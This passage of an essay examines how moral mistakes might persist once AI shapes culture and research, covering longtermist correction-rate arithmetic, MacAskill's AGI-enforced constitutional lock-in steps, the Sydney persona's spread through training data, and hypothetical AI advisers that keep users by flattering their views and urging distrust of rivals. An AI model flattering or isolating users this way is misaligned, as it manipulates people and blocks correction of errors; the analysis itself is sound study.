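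Values can change more slowly. *Short summary of What We Owe the Future*, about the philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book, gives the example of Confucianism, which stayed influential in China for over a thousand years. This suggests a yearly rate of change nearer 0.1%, whether or not the doctrine is mistaken. But MacAskill chose this example because it lasted, so it doesn't show how long values typically last.

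Medicine's rate would have to fall by a factor of about 40 or more to reach 0.01%, which is close to a threshold in Tarsney's calculations. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would give people a total of 10,000 extra years of healthy life, while pandemic research might help to prevent an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

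In the published version, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, the research does more expected good if events that would wipe out its effect are rarer than about 0.0135% a year. Tarsney intends the model to also cover lasting improvements in moral values. But this threshold assumes that humanity spreads through space and that $1 million improves its odds of survival by two in 100 trillion. If ten billion people stayed on Earth instead, the threshold would be about one in 50 million a year. A half-life of 6,900 years for a mistake could therefore count as very long or very short, depending on how large humanity's future is.

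Nobody knows the annual correction rate for a mistake about values, and this uncertainty greatly affects how long we should expect one to last. Someone might think there is a 90% chance that the rate is 2% and a 10% chance that it is 0.01%. They should then expect the mistake to last about 1,045 years on average, and 96% of that figure comes from the less likely case. Adding even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the rate is one in 100 million would raise the average above 100,000 years. Tarsney finds that such uncertainty strengthens the case for longtermism but also makes it depend on tiny chances of enormous stakes, which critics call fanaticism.

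### Institutions that preserve a decision

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that the usual causes of change could disappear. Until now, rulers have died, children have grown up with different values from their parents, and rivals and inventions have upset the established order. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, to remove many of these causes. People in power could live indefinitely, perhaps as software, and design successors who agree with them. A single dominant country would have no rivals to force it to change.

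MacAskill builds on *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They call values locked in once powerful actors hold only a few of the values that once seemed possible and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Locked-in values differ from a belief that resists evidence, because the people in power might be able to change their minds but never do. In MacAskill's retelling, a dominant government that wanted to preserve a constitution could do so in four steps.

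1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim at enforcing it.
2. It gives that AGI authority over the AI systems that serve as police and army.
3. It stores copies in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still follow the constitution.

The fourth step is meant to stop the gradual reinterpretation that changes most old laws. MacAskill compares it to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what they meant by the US Constitution.

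The feedback loop matters before these steps, because it could influence what the government writes into the constitution. None of the steps themselves requires people to learn from chatbots or chatbots to learn from people. A mistake with a 2% yearly chance of correction has an 82% chance of surviving ten years. If the government builds its institutions in those ten years, they could make an ordinary mistake permanent without the loop having to preserve it for thousands of years.

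A government that is secure for only ten years could also use them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such stages would cover 10,230 years. If each stage has a 90% chance of success, the government has a 35% chance of getting through all ten, and that chance keeps falling with further stages. If its risk of failure instead halves at every stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it has about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on control becoming more secure over time. This is plausible if technology improves and rivals disappear, but no past government has managed it for long.

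MacAskill expects this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the future will be. The estimate is his personal judgement, and he doesn't derive it from data in the essay.

### Culture that depends less on people

Errors may last even if no government plans them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ideas have always needed people to spread them, which limited the harm an idea could do. A community that adopted a ruinous ideology tended to lose out to others, and the ideology declined with it. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of a culture, an idea could keep spreading while it harms people. For example, walkers who fall ill after drinking from a spring stop recommending it, but AI systems that learn from one another's travel guides could keep recommending it because they don't drink the water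 themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues give Sydney as an early example of AI-made culture. Sydney was a volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, easily behaves similarly after a few lines of prompting.

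Sydney passed from one model to another through public text, much as in the feedback loop, but a model that can imitate a character when prompted hasn't taken on the character's views. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies now usually adjust their models to prevent the behaviour. Developers can evidently suppress a pattern they notice and dislike. A widely shared moral assumption would be harder to notice, and the developers might hold it themselves.

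Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to speed up cultural change. Popular beliefs could change every month while people gradually lost the ability to correct them. In that case, the loss of human influence would last longer than any single mistake.

### Groups that never converge

Mistakes could also last in a world where people disagree. Suppose three AI advisers with different political outlooks compete for users. Competition makes all three accurate on questions whose answers soon become known, such as next month's prices. But on questions such as whether a war is just, each adviser keeps its users by giving them the best arguments for what they already think and reasons to distrust the other two. Undecided people gradually pick an adviser. After that, the groups can still trade and bargain, but they no longer change one another's minds.

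Success on the quick questions could make this worse. A user whose adviser is right about prices every month has some reason to trust it about the war, although the two skills may be largely unrelated. Qiu and colleagues' diversity measure might also miss the problem, because people would still discuss as wide a range of concepts as before.

This is speculation, and experiments give some reason to doubt it. Costello and colleagues found that many people moved away from conspiracy theories when a chatbot gave them evidence, even if they had little trust in AI. But those people had agreed to the conversation. Forethought describes a possible future in which people withdraw into AI-filtered bubbles where they rarely meet outside views. It points out that cults already keep members by separating them from friends and relatives who ask questions.

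### Advice on philosophy and strategy

Mistakes are hardest to catch in moral philosophy and long-range strategy, because a wrong answer may never produce a result that exposes it. Tarsney cites research in which the accuracy of political and economic experts' forecasts fell to only somewhat above chance about five years ahead, and knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. An AI system that recommends a strategy for the next 200 years therefore has no relevant track record for a user to check.

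Some philosophers think that moral claims are true or false regardless of what anyone believes, while others think that a mistaken moral view is one people would give up after enough reflection. On either account, people can find a moral mistake only if someone thinks of the objection to it and others take the objection seriously.

An AI adviser could lead people to publish fewer objections without convincing anyone of a falsehood. Suppose that 300 serious papers discuss how much people today should sacrifice for people a thousand years from now. A model learns from them, and philosophers ask it which of their ideas are worth developing. It rates one unusual objection as weak because few of the papers mention anything like it, so most of the philosophers who thought of it drop it. The next model learns from a literature in which the objection is even rarer. Later readers may never come across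 it, even though nobody has refuted it.

The small size of this literature makes the effect stronger. If philosophers who use the adviser write 100 papers a year, within three years half of all papers on the question will have been written with its advice. The same number of pages about programming would be a tiny share of the millions that exist. The original papers may also provide less evidence than the same number of independent papers would, since many could rest on the same few thought experiments.

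Users would struggle to tell whether a different adviser was better. Forethought warns that people might stay with an early, flawed reasoning tool because they already trust it. This is especially risky when people have no agreed standard for good reasoning. Programmers, by contrast, can drop a coding tool when its code keeps failing.

Philosophy does have one advantage, which is that it rewards people for attacking accepted views. A philosopher can ask a model for the ten best objections to a paper as easily as for a summary, and some of those objections may be unpublished. The harm in the example comes from using the model to decide which ideas to drop. A journal or teacher with fixed tastes can have the same effect on a smaller scale.

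### Reasons to expect correction

People have overturned moral views that once seemed beyond question. Slavery was widely accepted for most of recorded history, and early abolitionists opposed it when few others did. Such cases show that a mistaken consensus can fall, but not how often this happens, because they leave out the mistakes people still make.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that living forever doesn't make anyone's values stable. People change their values within a lifetime, and firms, cities and nations, which can outlive all their members, often change theirs greatly. Software doesn't age, but it stops working properly as everything around it changes. Hanson thinks permanent values would require something like a sudden takeover by one AI system, which he considers unlikely.

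Hanson was responding to MacAskill's 2022 book, and the 2025 essay answers part of his objection. A government that reloads an unchanged AGI doesn't need the systems that learn and change to stay stable. It still depends on the first AGI having the intended goals and on nobody with enough power deciding to switch it off. MacAskill also describes how values could persist without a takeover. If defending territory becomes much easier than attacking it, several powers could each keep their own values indefinitely.

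MacAskill and Hanson also disagree about the remedy. In his book, MacAskill proposes a long period of reflection before humanity makes irreversible choices, with institutions that stop any one culture from dominating in the meantime. Hanson replies that an authority strong enough to limit competition between values could itself freeze those values. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to keep their other options open.

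Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) objects that MacAskill compares the present to molten glass, still soft enough to shape, without offering a measure of how easily a society can change. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* supports the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but lists it among the weakest parts of a larger argument and calls the original treatment "pretty hand-wavy".

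New generations can also correct mistakes. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them, and suggests that moral progress may work in the same way. People could lose this advantage if they chose the values of their successors, whether children or AI systems. Training a new AI model from scratch also corrects mistakes, to a small extent. In Le's experiments, models trained this way repeated fewer outdated addresses than models that started from their predecessor's weights, but they also gave fewer current ones.

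Separate societies also improve the odds that someone will notice a mistake. If ten societies each have an independent 0.5% chance of correcting it in a given year, there is about a 5% chance that at least one will. The others can then learn from that example, as long as they can see it and are free to copy it. If all ten societies consulted the same AI model, their chances of correcting the mistake would be less independent.

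AI could also make criticism much easier. Forethought imagines tools that trace a claim to its source, flag persuasive but misleading language, attach corrections to any web page and show how often a person or organisation has been right. Such tools could raise the yearly chance that a mistake is corrected. If that chance is 2% and AI allows ten times as many independent attempts to find the mistake, it rises to about 18% and the mistake's half-life falls to under four years. Good tools also help people to recognise and build better ones, so this process can reinforce itself too.

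Forethought doesn't assume that the better outcome will happen. People and institutions have usually adapted to new forms of deception, but AI may change the information around them faster than they can adapt. Propaganda also used to need many willing helpers, some of whom could refuse or change sides, and automated systems could replace them. But Forethought thinks some of the tools naturally favour the defence, because a claim's history is hard to fake.

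### When AI does more of the research

The loop works differently if AI systems do research as well as give advice. A system that runs its own experiments adds new data, which can expose a mistake that people and models share. Writing philosophy based on reading other philosophy doesn't add such data, only more text.

By the end of 12 rounds in the citation experiment by Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), about 84% of the models' citations went to model-written papers. Those papers contained no new experiments, and the researchers decided how many to add. In a real field, that share would depend on how much machine-written work journals accepted and how many people kept writing.

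A larger number of AI researchers could still speed up correction, but they would help less if they shared blind spots. Suppose that a critic has a 2% chance of spotting a certain mistake in a year. The chance that a thousand critics with unrelated blind spots would all miss it that year is about one in 600 million. If a thousand copies of one model have exactly the same blind spots, their combined chance of spotting it is still 2%. Real copies would do somewhat better, because they get different instructions and their answers vary at random, but a thousand of them could be only as effective as a much smaller number of independent critics.

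AI researchers may also read and build on one another's work much faster than people can check it. If their field produces one round of papers a week and only people can spot a particular mistake, a half-life of 35 years covers about 1,800 rounds. By the time someone found the mistake, many later results could depend on it, and that person would have to work out which were still sound.
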